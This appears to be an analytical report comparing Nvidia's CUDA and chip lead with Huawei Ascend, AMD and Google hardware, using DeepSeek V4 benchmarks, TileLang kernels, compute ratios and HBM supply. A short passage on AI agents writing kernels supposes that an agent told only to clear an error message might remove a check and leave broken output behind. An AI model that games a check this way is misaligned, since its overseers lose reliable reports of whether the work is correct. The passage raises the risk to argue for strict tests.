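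Meta serves AI models to its users on TPUs through TorchTPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. Meta helped to build TorchTPU and has large engineering teams, so it is not typical of the customers Google hopes to attract. Amazon is taking a similar approach with TorchNeuron, which connects PyTorch to Trainium. EconoTimes' *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips* (2026) reports that Amazon opened a public beta of TorchNeuron as Google released TorchTPU.

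## CUDA and its rivals: how strong the software lead is

TorchTPU and TorchNeuron let developers keep most of their PyTorch code when they switch from Nvidia's chips. But they lose what Nvidia and its users have built around CUDA since 2007, and anyone who trains models the way DeepSeek does would miss a lot of it.

### What Nvidia's lead consists of

The oldest part of Nvidia's software lead is its libraries, collections of ready-made kernels such as cuBLAS for matrix multiplication and cuDNN for neural networks. Nvidia has been tuning such libraries for nearly two decades. According to McMahon, CUDA found its first users because many people already owned Nvidia gaming cards that could run it, and because the company's engineers helped scientists move their algorithms to the GPU one at a time. In 2012 researchers used CUDA to train AlexNet, an image-recognition network that drew many others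 to deep learning.

PyTorch adds to Nvidia's advantage because its developers test and tune new features on Nvidia chips first, and the standard installation works on them without further setup. Huawei's adapter, torch_npu, is separate from PyTorch's main code. A Huawei engineer said at a 2024 meeting that changes to PyTorch were not automatically tested against such adapters, so an update could make them unstable.

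Nvidia's software lead also depends on people who know the platform. An intern who had spent six months on Huawei's Ascend 910B chips wrote in February 2025 that solutions to bugs were hard to find online, and that Huawei's own engineers had to solve some of them. One reader guessed that CANN would need until 2027 to mature and stabilize. Huawei has sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to rewrite CUDA-based training code, much as Nvidia once helped scientists. It has also begun to pay for outside help. Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources AscendNPU IR And Triton-Ascend* mentions internships and rewards for single tasks, which Huawei advertises on the pages of its open-source compiler projects.

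Debugging and measuring tools are probably a smaller part of Nvidia's software lead than they used to be. The Shenzhen team that moved V4's training to the Ascend 910C could see how long each kernel took and how busy it kept the arithmetic units. Years of forum posts by CUDA users who have already hit the same errors are harder to replace.

### Running V4, and running it fast

All this matters most when a new model contains operations that no library covers yet. V4 had several, including its sparse attention and hyper-connections. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) of the analysis firm SemiAnalysis measured how well the larger version, V4-Pro, ran on different chips from the day of its release. They mainly used vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running language models.

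| Chips | On the day of release | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200, B300 and GB200 | Most published set-ups worked without major problems | B200 about 1.7 times as fast after six weeks |
| AMD MI355X | 1 to 2 tokens per second for each user | More than 100 times the throughput after 26 days |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | Worked, with tuned kernels and a guide from Huawei | No comparable measurements by June |

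Getting V4-Pro to run on AMD's MI355X took little work, because PyTorch could substitute slow general-purpose code for the missing kernels. But the model produced one or two tokens per second, which is slower than people read. AMD's engineers spent most of a month replacing the substitutes with proper kernels to make it fast.

The largest relative gain came from the first round of easy fixes. A few days later the team got the experts working in FP4, the format in which DeepSeek released them, so the chip had fewer bytes to read. With new kernels for the hyper-connections, the MI355X overtook Nvidia's older H200 in settings where each user gets slower responses. ATOM, AMD's own program for running models, responded somewhat faster at first, but it could serve only one user at a time because its code reserved memory for a single text.

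Such a delay matters more if a company changes models often. If it adopts a new one every six months, a 26-day delay takes up about 14% of the time before the next one. The company could keep running its old model in the meantime, but a competitor with Nvidia chips could offer the new one almost a month earlier.

Nvidia's own program, TensorRT-LLM, also did badly. One of its kernels assumed that each token's vector has 4,096 numbers, as in V4-Flash, but V4-Pro's vectors have 7,168, so the program stopped with an error. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that raised the error without adding support for the larger size. For more than a week, V4-Pro ran under the program's default settings but produced nonsense, and SemiAnalysis wrote the fix.

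The quick support on Nvidia chips came from the maintainers of vLLM and SGLang, with help from Nvidia's engineers, and much less from Nvidia's own product. This helps Nvidia because it doesn't have to do all the work itself, but it is also a weakness because both programs are open source and rivals can add support for their chips, as AMD did with SGLang.

### Why Huawei was ready on the first day

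When DeepSeek released V3 and R1, only CUDA supported them well from the start, according to Shan and colleagues. Huawei's CANN also supported V4 well from the start. Within hours of V4's release, Huawei announced that both versions of its new chip, the Ascend 950PR and 950DT, supported the model, the South China Morning Post reported. DeepSeek served part of its traffic from Huawei chips from the first day.

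Huawei's engineers did more than translate Nvidia code. Before a chip can run sparse attention, software has to decide which core handles which part of the text. With Nvidia chips, the server's CPU often does this planning. The Ascend 950 has small CPU cores of its own, so Huawei moved the planning there. The planning runs once per step of text generation, at the same time as other calculations, and later kernels reuse the result. Huawei also scheduled the shared expert's calculation to run entirely while the chosen experts' calculations are running.

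Huawei had a head start on V4, however, because DeepSeek gave it the model in advance and withheld it from US chipmakers. Huawei also had practice with DeepSeek's models. In 2025 its engineers quickly published instructions for running V3.2-Exp, an experimental model with sparse attention, and the Chinese chipmakers Cambricon and Hygon added support too, according to Tom's Hardware.

AI Proem's *Part 2*, an essay on what V4 means for both chipmakers, argues that running V4 doesn't make CANN equal to CUDA, but does give China's chipmakers a common model to tune their software on. This seems right, since a small company with an unusual model and no contact at Huawei would probably have a first month more like AMD's. The launch also tested only inference. Training also needs kernels for the backward pass, and the Shenzhen team reached an MFU of only 11.67% with the published recipes for the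 older 910C.

### The tie that PTX creates

DeepSeek's work on V3 can support opposite conclusions about CUDA. DeepSeek's own kernels got more out of the H800 than Nvidia's standard software did, so Nvidia's libraries are convenient but not essential for a team this skilled. But those kernels also tie DeepSeek more closely to Nvidia because they use PTX, which AMD's tools for translating CUDA don't convert.

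*DeepEP*, the communication library that DeepSeek published after V3, shows how closely code can be tied to Nvidia's chips. Its kernels are built around NVLink, and they use a PTX instruction that Nvidia intends only for reading data that doesn't change to read memory that other chips are writing to. Nvidia doesn't define the result. DeepSeek tested that this works on Hopper chips and added a switch to turn it off elsewhere. Code like this may not carry over safely even to Nvidia's next chip.

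The skill behind such code carries over to other chips much better than the code itself. *AMLA* (2025) describes a kernel for latent attention on Huawei's Ascend 910 that reaches 86.8% of the chip's peak speed, compared with 66.7% for DeepSeek's FlashMLA kernel on the H800. When a chip calculates attention block by block, it must repeatedly rescale its running result. Multiplying a floating-point number by a power of two changes only its exponent, so the kernel can rescale with an integer addition instead of a multiplication. The kernel also moves data while the matrix units are calculating.

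The result shows that a well-written kernel can use a Huawei chip as fully as an Nvidia one, at least for this operation, though most operations on Huawei chips have had far less attention. The Ascend is still slower than the H800 here. If one Ascend device peaks at 353 trillion operations per second, as assumed earlier, 86.8% of that is about 306 trillion, or 613 trillion for a chip made of two such dies. On the H800, 66.7% of peak is about 660 trillion.

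### TileLang: a kernel in ten lines

Developers who want fast kernels without writing them separately for each chip can use a portable kernel language. DeepSeek chose TileLang, which began at Peking University and builds on TVM, an existing open-source compiler. The following is the core of a TileLang kernel for the matrix product Y = X @ W, where X has M rows and K columns, and W has K rows and N columns:

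```python
with T.Kernel(N // 128, M // 128, threads=128) as (bx, by):
    X_tile = T.alloc_shared((128, 64), "bfloat16")
    W_tile = T.alloc_shared((64, 128), "bfloat16")
    Y_tile = T.alloc_fragment((128, 128), "float32")
    T.clear(Y_tile)
    for k in T.Pipelined(K // 64, num_stages=3):
        T.copy(X[by * 128, k * 64], X_tile)
        T.copy(W[k * 64, bx * 128], W_tile)
        T.gemm(X_tile, W_tile, Y_tile)
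    T.copy(Y_tile, Y[by * 128, bx * 128])
```

The first line cuts Y into tiles of 128 by 128 and gives each tile to a group of 128 threads. If all the matrices are 4,096 by 4,096, there are 1,024 tiles. The next lines reserve space in the chip's small, fast shared memory for pieces of X and W, and in its even faster registers for the running sums. The loop then multiplies 64 pairs of pieces and adds each product to the sums. With `num_stages=3`, the chip fetches later pieces while it multiplies the current ones.

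The programmer chooses the tile sizes, the kind of memory and the number of stages. The compiler decides which thread copies which numbers, when threads wait for one another, and which instructions to use. According to 雷峰网's *DeepSeek 开源算子工具大礼包，联手华为昇腾，手撕 CUDA 绑定！*, a Chinese article on TileLang, the compiler keeps the rules for each make of chip in a separate part. The compiler can turn the `T.gemm` line into Tensor Core instructions for Nvidia, AMD's own matrix instructions, or AscendC for Huawei. A full matrix kernel takes a little over 30 lines in TileLang and usually more than 500 in CUDA, according to the article.

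The same program won't necessarily be fast everywhere. In BF16, each piece of X or W takes up 16 kilobytes, so three stages need 96 kilobytes of shared memory. On a chip with less, the programmer has to choose fewer stages or smaller tiles. Small tiles mean less arithmetic for each byte the chip loads. For a tile of Y with m rows and n columns,

operations per byte = 2 × m × n × k ÷ (2 × (m × k + k × n)) = m × n ÷ (m + n)

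where k is the depth of each piece. A tile of 128 by 128 gives 64 operations per byte, and one of 64 by 64 gives only 32. A developer who moves a TileLang kernel to another chip can keep its structure but should expect to tune these numbers again.

### TileLang and Triton

OpenAI's Triton is older and more widely used. Its programmers also work with tiles but leave more to the compiler, including where in the chip's memory to keep each tile. This makes Triton easier to write, but programmers can do less when the compiler chooses poorly. The Shenzhen team, for instance, had to rewrite four Triton kernels in AscendC to make them fast.

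TileLang does well in most published tests. According to 雷峰网, it beat Triton on several important kernels on Nvidia's H100 and matched cuBLAS. tile-ai, the group that maintains the language, lists a latent-attention kernel of only 80 lines and a version for AMD's MI300X that ran as fast as AMD's hand-written assembly. These are the project's own results for kernels it chose to tune, so they show what experts can achieve with the language rather than what newcomers should expect.

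Chipmakers have good reason to support both Triton and TileLang, since any kernel a developer writes in either language might later run on their chips. *Quickly Developing Powerful Flash Attention Using TileLang on AMD Instinct MI300X GPU* (Huang and Wang, 2026), by two AMD authors, teaches TileLang and calls the difficulty of writing kernels a long-standing bottleneck for ROCm. Huawei has open-sourced its version of Triton for Ascend chips and AscendNPU IR, a compiler layer that other languages can use. AscendNPU IR's *TileLang Integration* describes how TileLang connects to that layer.

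DeepSeek adopted TileLang for V4 because the new model needed many small kernels that no library contained, and its researchers kept changing the design. TileLang let them fuse operations without writing hundreds of lines of CUDA each time. DeepSeek now writes most of the kernels for training its V4 models in TileLang, according to its statement in *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限* (龙). The company says other high-level languages don't let programmers reach the limits of the hardware. It also has a political aim, a software ecosystem that doesn't depend on foreign companies.

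### The release of 30 September 2026

On that day DeepSeek published Ascend support for TileLang and five libraries. It said each part corresponded to one it had already published for Nvidia chips. Shan and Patel's links to the code for all six parts show how DeepSeek divided it.

| Tool | What it does | Where the Ascend version is |
|---|---|---|
| TileLang | Compiles kernels from one language for several makes of chip | In the main project |
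| TileKernels | Routes tokens to experts, converts number formats and does other smaller operations | With the Nvidia version |
| FlashMLA | Calculates attention, including sparse attention | With the Nvidia version |
| DeepSelect | Picks out the data that later steps need | With the Nvidia version |
| DeepGEMM | Multiplies matrices | In a separate project |
| DeepEP | Sends tokens to experts on other chips and collects the results | In a separate project |

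The two separate projects handle the work that depends most on the hardware. DeepGEMM's Nvidia version relies on Tensor Cores, and DeepEP's relies on NVLink and Nvidia's network. DeepSeek presumably found little code worth sharing between the two makes of chip.

A single library can contain separate code for two makes of chip. *TileKernels* (Wang, Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a second backend, the part of the software that produces code for a particular chip. The software selects the backend automatically when a program starts. Developers call the same Python functions on both makes of chip, so they don't have to change their training code, but DeepSeek's engineers still have to maintain both backends.

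TileKernels supports only Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips and Huawei's Ascend 950, which needs CANN 9.2 or later. It doesn't support the 910C that the Shenzhen team used or AMD's chips, although TileLang itself supports AMD. A portable language reduces the work of supporting another chip, but developers still have to do that work for each library.

DeepSeek says its components came close to the hardware's limits in several key tests. More important for training, it says every TileLang kernel it uses in training now has a fast version for the Ascend. In April it had documented only an inference test of one fused kernel on the Ascend. The new kernels remove a large obstacle to the reported plan of training V5 on Huawei chips, but fast kernels aren't enough for a stable run. 雷峰网 points out that DeepSeek also has to replace NCCL, Nvidia's library for exchanging data between chips, with Huawei's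 HCCL, which handles faults differently. A mistake in one exchange can spoil a training run without any error message. At the time of the release, DeepSeek still relied mainly on Nvidia chips for training.

Huawei played a large part in this. DeepSeek credited Huawei's engineers with unreserved support and said the two companies were jointly developing a system of 128 linked Ascend 950 chips. Reuters' *DeepSeek Partners With Huawei To Develop Chip Programming Tools* (2026) describes the release as the latest sign of closer ties between Chinese companies looking for alternatives to Nvidia. In Shan and Patel's view, Huawei supplies chips that DeepSeek can't get elsewhere in sufficient numbers, and in return DeepSeek supplies demanding models and the engineers to make them run well.

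Two months later, on 1 December, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its own customers from Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that this is the production code for V4.1 Flash, a later and smaller model. Chu (2026) writes in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, that most such software had been tuned for CUDA for years, while users of Chinese chips had to adapt it themselves. Developers who prefer vLLM can also run V4 on the Ascend 950, which vLLM's *Release Notes* list as supported from end to end.

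These releases weaken Nvidia's software lead most for a Chinese company that wants to run a DeepSeek model on new Huawei chips. Such a company can now use code that DeepSeek has tested by serving its own customers. The releases help much less with other model designs, or on the hundreds of thousands of older chips Huawei has already sold.

### AI agents as kernel writers

If the lead is mostly work that skilled people have already done, AI agents could reduce it by doing the same work for other chips. Meta's agents already do this for AMD chips, and the Shenzhen team's AuraKernel does it for Huawei's, though it sped up the most time-consuming kernels only modestly. The *vllm_ascend* project, vLLM's add-on for Huawei chips, now includes instructions that AI agents such as Claude can follow to adapt new models.

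Cheaper porting would matter most for smaller jobs. In the earlier example of V4 on Ascend chips, tuning cost $2 million and saved about $130,000 for every 100 billion training tokens, so it paid for itself after about 1.5 trillion tokens. If agents cut the cost of tuning to $200,000, the break-even point would fall to

$200,000 ÷ $130,000 × 100 billion ≈ 150 billion tokens

Many more companies train on that amount of text than on 1.5 trillion tokens. An agent could also shorten the wait after a release like V4's. AMD's engineers spent much of their month on kernels whose correct results were already known, so an agent can test its attempts automatically.

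But agents are also best at writing CUDA. In 2025, Wen and colleagues had seven language models write kernels for Nvidia, Google and Huawei chips, and the models did poorly on the platforms that appeared less in their training data. Models have since become much better at programming, and AuraKernel shows that an agent can learn from its own measurements on a chip. A language like TileLang may also help, since an agent has to write 30 lines correctly instead of 500, though it has fewer examples to learn from than in CUDA.

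Agents need strict tests, especially on a platform where few people would notice a mistake. An agent told only to get rid of an error message might make a change like the faulty repair to TensorRT-LLM. AuraKernel's fixed tests guard against this for single kernels, but nobody can check every change that quickly in a training run on thousands of chips, where a small error may show up only after weeks.

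Nvidia's customers can use the same agents, and even CUDA code can still be improved. V4-Pro worked well on the B200 from the first day, yet engineers made it about 1.7 times as fast there within six weeks. Agents will therefore probably do more to make moving to another chip quicker and cheaper than to close the remaining gap in speed.

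## Four Huawei chips for one Nvidia chip? Measuring the hardware lead

Better software can bring a chip closer to its peak speed, but it can't raise the peak. In the leaked investor session of 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that the company's allocation of 16,000 Huawei chips was worth about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series GPUs, the Blackwell generation that includes the B200 and B300. Cunningham tested this four-to-one ratio and found that it depends on what is being compared. Matching one Nvidia chip takes about two Huawei chips for memory, three to five for arithmetic and inference, and eight to ten for training a leading model.

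### The chips on paper

The table gives the makers' specifications. Arithmetic rates are in trillions of operations per second, and link speeds are for one direction within each chip's fastest network.

| Chip | 16-bit | FP8 | FP4 | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Links (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H800 | 989 | ≈1,980 | – | 80 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,500 | ≈5,000 | 13,500 | 288 | 8.0 | 0.9 |
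| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 | – | – | 128 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | ≈390 | ≈780 | 1,560 | 112 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | ≈500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 144 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| AMD MI300X | 1,307 | ≈2,610 | – | 192 | 5.3 | 0.45 |
| Google Ironwood | ≈2,310 | 4,610 | – | 192 | 7.4 | 0.6 |

Rates marked ≈ are calculated from another format, assuming that halving the bits doubles the speed. A dash means the chip has no arithmetic units for that format. Most of the figures for Nvidia, AMD and the 910C come from *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), and those for the 950DT come from *Huawei’s Ascend 950 AI processor* (Peddie). The B300's FP4 rate and most of the link speeds come from Epoch AI. Zyphra trained ZAYA1 on the MI300X. AMD's newer MI350X has as much memory as the B300.

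The numbers for Huawei's newest chips are the least certain. Huawei's roadmap, as Tom's Hardware lists it, gave the 950PR an FP4 rate of 2,000 trillion operations per second, 128 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second. The 950PR card that Huawei launched in early 2026 falls short of all three. Tom's Hardware reports 1,560 trillion operations per second and 112 gigabytes, and the market research firm TrendForce reports 1.4 terabytes per second. The table still uses the roadmap's numbers for the 950DT, which may also be too high. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DTs shipping in 2026 have only 96 gigabytes of memory.

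### What a chip without FP8 loses

The Ascend 910C is the only chip in the table that can't multiply FP8 numbers. Its users have to train in BF16 instead, which in theory halves the speed a chip of its size could reach. The practical loss is smaller, since FP8 probably made V3's training only 10% to 20% faster. Without FP8, users also need more memory and have to send more data to the model's experts.

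The 910C does have 8-bit integer arithmetic (INT8), and Cunningham notes that DeepSeek has converted its models to INT8 to run them on this chip. Integers are evenly spaced, so in a group of numbers scaled together, the largest can be at most 127 times the smallest above zero. In DeepSeek's FP8 format, that ratio is more than 200,000. Engineers can convert a finished model once and check its answers, but training produces new gradients at every step, many of them tiny, so INT8's narrow range is a much greater risk in training.

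Huawei's newer chips support FP8, but they gain less from it than one would expect. The 950DT's FP8 rate of 1,000 trillion operations per second is only a third higher than the 910C's 16-bit rate, and its 16-bit rate is probably lower than the 910C's. Epoch AI explains that Huawei shrank the chip's two logic dies, which do the arithmetic, from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres each. Manufacturing defects ruin large dies more often than small ones, and Huawei now depends on China's SMIC, whose process is less mature than that of Taiwan's TSMC, which reportedly made many of the 910C's dies. A developer who has to train in BF16 may therefore be better off with the older chip.

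### Two to one, or ten to one?

The answer changes with the format and the task:

| Comparison with one B300 | Huawei chips needed | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory size and bandwidth, 950DT | 2 | Specification |
| 16-bit arithmetic, 910C | 3.3 | Specification |
| FP8 arithmetic, 950DT | 5 | Specification, partly calculated |
| FP4 arithmetic, 950DT | 6.75 | Specification |
| Inference, 950DT | 2.9 to 3.3 | Model estimate |
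| Inference with V4-Pro on DeepSeek's allocation | 3 to 5 | Nvidia measured, Huawei estimated |
| Training, 910C or 950DT | 8 to 10 | Model estimate |

Liang's figure may come from DeepSeek's own experience. Blablová and Rahman cite DeepSeek tests in which a 910C reached about 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100. A B300 has about 2.5 times the H100's 16-bit rate, so it would match about 4.2 910Cs (2.5 ÷ 0.6). This estimate mixes a measurement with a specification, but it supports four to one as a reasonable rule of thumb for arithmetic speed.

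The gap is smaller for inference because generating text requires a chip to repeatedly read the model's parameters and the stored data for earlier tokens from memory. Speed then depends more on memory bandwidth, where Huawei is only a factor of two behind. Cunningham checks the estimate against a public test in which a rack of 72 GB300s, the B300's rack version, processed about 79 billion tokens a day, or 1.1 billion per chip. By Cunningham's model, 16,000 Ascend chips running V4-Pro could process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day after allowing for downtime and uneven demand. That is 190 to 300 million per chip, so one GB300 would match roughly four to six Ascends. Without the allowance for downtime and uneven demand, it would match only two and a half. The test also favoured Nvidia because it used shorter prompts and better-tuned software.

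The Chinese AI company MiniMax goes much further, claiming that its M4 model generates 1,589 tokens per second on each 950DT, as many as rival models do on a GB300 (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). But this compares different models, and a model that reads less data per token will be faster on any chip. The 950DT has half the GB300's memory bandwidth, so it could match the GB300 on the same model only if much of the GB300's bandwidth went to waste.

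In training, the larger ratio comes partly from peak speed and partly from how much of it the chips use. Cunningham's estimate of 49 days for a run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations on 50,000 950DTs compares with about five days on as many GB300s. Counting all lost time, this implies

2.4 × 10²⁵ ÷ (50,000 × 49 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 113 trillion useful operations per second

on each 950DT and about 1,110 trillion on each GB300. Those rates are 23% and 44% of the chips' 16-bit peaks. So the B300's fivefold lead in peak arithmetic accounts for half of the story, and an assumed twofold lead in using it for the other half.

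Published training runs give a rough check on that assumption. Nvidia's engineers reached about 1,000 trillion useful operations per second with V3's design on the GB200, the GB300's predecessor. The Shenzhen team's tuned port reached about 240 trillion per 910C, counting both dies, so it would take about four 910Cs to match one GB200. For Huawei's Pangu run on the older 910B, the ratio was about 16 to one, or eight to one if the result is doubled to allow for the 910C's higher peak. The Shenzhen result comes from fine-tuning on a fairly small cluster and leaves out time lost to failures, so eight to ten Huawei chips per Nvidia chip is plausible for a long pre-training run today. Better software could bring that down towards five.

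Cost matters more to a buyer than these ratios. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT, which has no official price, and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Matching one B300 in inference would take three 950DTs, which would cost 50% more than the B300. Matching it in training would take eight to ten, which would cost four to five times as much. DeepSeek's low training cost would therefore not carry over to Huawei's chips at these prices, even with good software.

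### When links are fast enough

The hardware lead depends on the links between chips as well as on arithmetic and memory, because a mixture-of-experts model has to send tokens from one chip to another. *DeepSeek-V4* gives a condition for when this traffic adds no time. Let C be a chip's peak arithmetic rate, B the bandwidth of its links and d the inner width of an expert.

V4's experts do 2d operations for each byte of traffic, so sending takes no longer than calculating if

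C ÷ B ≤ 2d

In V4-Pro, d is 3,072, and the limit is 6,144 operations in the time a chip's links take to carry one byte. The table uses FP8 rates because V4's mix of FP4 parameters and FP8 activations runs at the FP8 rate on current chips.

| System | C (trillions per second) | B (gigabytes per second) | C ÷ B | Within 6,144? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800, between servers | 1,980 | 50 | 39,600 | No, 6.4 times too high |
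| H800, within a server | 1,980 | 200 | 9,900 | No, 1.6 times too high |
| GB300, within a rack | 5,000 | 900 | 5,600 | Yes, just |
| GB300, between racks | 5,000 | 100 | 50,000 | No, 8.1 times too high |
| Ascend 950DT, within its system | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Yes, with six times the bandwidth needed |

The H800 fails this test by a wide margin, yet DeepSeek trained V3 on it. One reason is that no chip runs at its peak for long. V3 averaged 385 trillion useful operations per second on each H800, which lowers C ÷ B between servers to 7,700. That is still above V3's limit of 4,096, which is lower than V4's because V3's experts are narrower. But DeepSeek sends each token to at most four servers, and only one copy to each. Each copy therefore serves at least two of the token's eight experts on average, which doubles the limit to about 8,200. V3 falls just within that limit, which is consistent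 with DeepSeek's report that communication and computation took about equally long. Without the four-server cap and the shared copies, the H800's network would have been too slow.

The 950DT has a large surplus partly because its arithmetic is slow, and a slow chip needs less data. Its 1,000 gigabytes per second also means less than Nvidia's 900. In an Nvidia rack, all 72 chips can send at full speed at once to any of the others. Huawei's Atlas 950 system can link up to 8,192 chips, but according to Epoch AI, the system's network has several levels, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the system. Each chip can send 1,000 gigabytes per second into this shared network, but traffic to a distant chip may get much less. Still, a 950DT needs only about 163 gigabytes per second to meet DeepSeek's condition, so the experts can probably spread over many chips before the network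 slows them down.

Latency, the delay before data arrives, also limits performance. The formula treats traffic as a steady stream, but experts exchange many small messages, and each takes time to start. Epoch AI reports that, according to Huawei, 96% of the messages in very wide expert parallelism are only two bytes long. For messages that short, latency matters far more than bandwidth.

### What this does to the value of Nvidia's links

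DeepSeek argues that once a chip's links meet the condition, more bandwidth brings diminishing returns. It asks chipmakers to aim for this balance between bandwidth and computing power instead of making links ever faster. Model designers can also lower the bandwidth needed, as DeepSeek did by widening V4's experts. Methods like these reduce what a buyer gains from Nvidia's faster links, and they help Huawei, whose chips have fast links relative to their computing power.

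Yet Nvidia's racks are also especially useful for models like DeepSeek's. Shan and colleagues found that GB300 racks beat every other system they tested with V4-Pro, at all response speeds, when the model used multi-token prediction to generate text faster. They attribute this mainly to the size of the NVLink network, which lets all expert traffic in a rack avoid the slower network between servers. Spreading the experts over more chips also reduces memory traffic. With eight chips, each holds 48 of V4-Pro's 384 experts per layer, but with 64, each would hold six. Each expert then receives tokens from more users at once, so the chip reads the expert's parameters fewer times per token.

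A dense model would gain much less from such a rack because it has no experts to send tokens to. The spread of large mixture-of-experts models therefore makes Nvidia's best networks more valuable, even though DeepSeek's methods make them less necessary. Which effect is stronger depends on how fast arithmetic improves. Shan and colleagues describe a kernel for the GB300 that uses four bits for both parameters and activations. If tokens are also sent to the experts in four bits, the limit rises to about 7,400 operations per byte, but the chip's peak rises to 13,500 trillion operations per second and C ÷ B to 15,000. At that speed, even the links within the rack would be too slow for computation to hide all the traffic. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, doubles the bandwidth of these links to 1,800 gigabytes per second.

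### Power

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them, which uses more electricity. SemiAnalysis compared Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 910C chips, with Nvidia's rack of 72 GB200s. The Huawei system can do almost twice as much BF16 arithmetic per second, but it draws 4.1 times the power, so each operation takes about 2.5 times as much energy.

Other figures support this. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 910Cs in such systems would draw about 23 megawatts, or 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Four of them would use 5.8 kilowatts, while Shan and colleagues put one B200 at about 2.2, including the data centre's own consumption.

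In Cunningham's model, the 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as the GB300, and a third as much as the 910C. This may be optimistic, because the 950PR, which has the same arithmetic dies, is rated at 600 watts and the B300 at 1,200. If the 950DT also needed 600 watts, the three chips that match one B300 would draw 1,800. Chips often draw less than their rating when memory limits their speed, and networks and cooling add to both totals, so only measurements on working systems can settle this. Software also changes the result, since the tuning that made V4-Pro about 1.7 times as fast on the B200 raised its output per megawatt by the same factor.

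Higher electricity use is a smaller obstacle than the price of the chips. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running a 910C at 1.4 kilowatts for a year costs about $1,200, compared with roughly $20,000 to buy a new Ascend chip. But a company with a fixed power supply can install fewer chips if each uses more electricity.

### How many chips Huawei can make

Even if it took few Huawei chips to replace one from Nvidia, that would not help developers who can't get them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. In computing power, Huawei's would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. Press reports give similar totals for Huawei, with TrendForce citing a plan for 1.6 million chips, including about 600,000 of the 910C.

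The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the arithmetic dies and feed them data. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, had already named HBM as the bottleneck in September 2025. Chinese companies built up a stockpile of foreign HBM before US export controls tightened in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. Epoch AI's breakdown for that year shows how scarce the best memory is:

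| Chip | Estimated number in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, not HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

So half of the chips are 950PRs, which Huawei designed mainly for reading prompts, a stage of inference that needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory bandwidth. Only 320,000 are 950DTs, the version meant for training and generating text. If eight to ten of these match one GB300, they would do as much training as 32,000 to 40,000 GB300s. That is enough to train several large models if developers used none of the chips to serve customers, but DeepSeek and its competitors need them for both training and serving.

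The 950DT is also new. The first 950DT cluster began operating in November 2026, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). The project cost about $150 million, which would buy at most 7,500 chips at $20,000 each. The older 910C is far more common. Huawei said in September that customers had installed more than 1,000 systems based on it, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each system had 384 chips, that would be at least 384,000 chips.

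More Chinese memory will help, but Epoch AI expects the bottleneck to shift to the chips themselves. Without smuggled or stockpiled HBM, Huawei's output would be about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028. Nvidia's lead in usable HBM would fall from 73 times to 11 times by then, but its lead in arithmetic per gigabyte would grow from 2.7 times to 9 times. US export rules keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors as TSMC into the same area.

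Huawei's next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, is due in the first quarter of 2027 with 288 gigabytes of memory and 9.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (2026). Huawei's earlier roadmap had put the 960 series at the end of that year. The new chip would match the memory size of Nvidia's B300 and slightly exceed its bandwidth, but Nvidia's Rubin reaches 22 terabytes per second. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in peak arithmetic per chip to grow to about 17.5 times in 2027, so a four-to-one ratio would no longer describe the gap between the two companies' newest chips.

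## Nvidia's share fall of January 2025, and who has bought computing power since

Faster chips are worth less to Nvidia if its customers need far fewer of them. Fear of that drove Nvidia's shares down almost 17% on Monday, 27 January 2025, to $118.58. The fall erased $589 billion, often rounded up to $600 billion, from a company worth about $3.5 trillion the Friday before. The Edge Singapore called this the biggest one-day loss in US stock-market history, more than double the previous record, Nvidia's own $279 billion loss in September 2024.

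### What investors feared, and what the industry replied

V3's training cost had been public for a month by then without causing such alarm. On 20 January DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model it had built on V3, and far more people took notice. By Barchart's account, investors reasoned that DeepSeek had matched US models for under $6 million on downgraded H800 chips, so AI companies might soon need fewer of Nvidia's expensive GPUs. The heavy recent spending on AI data centres also began to look doubtful, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025).

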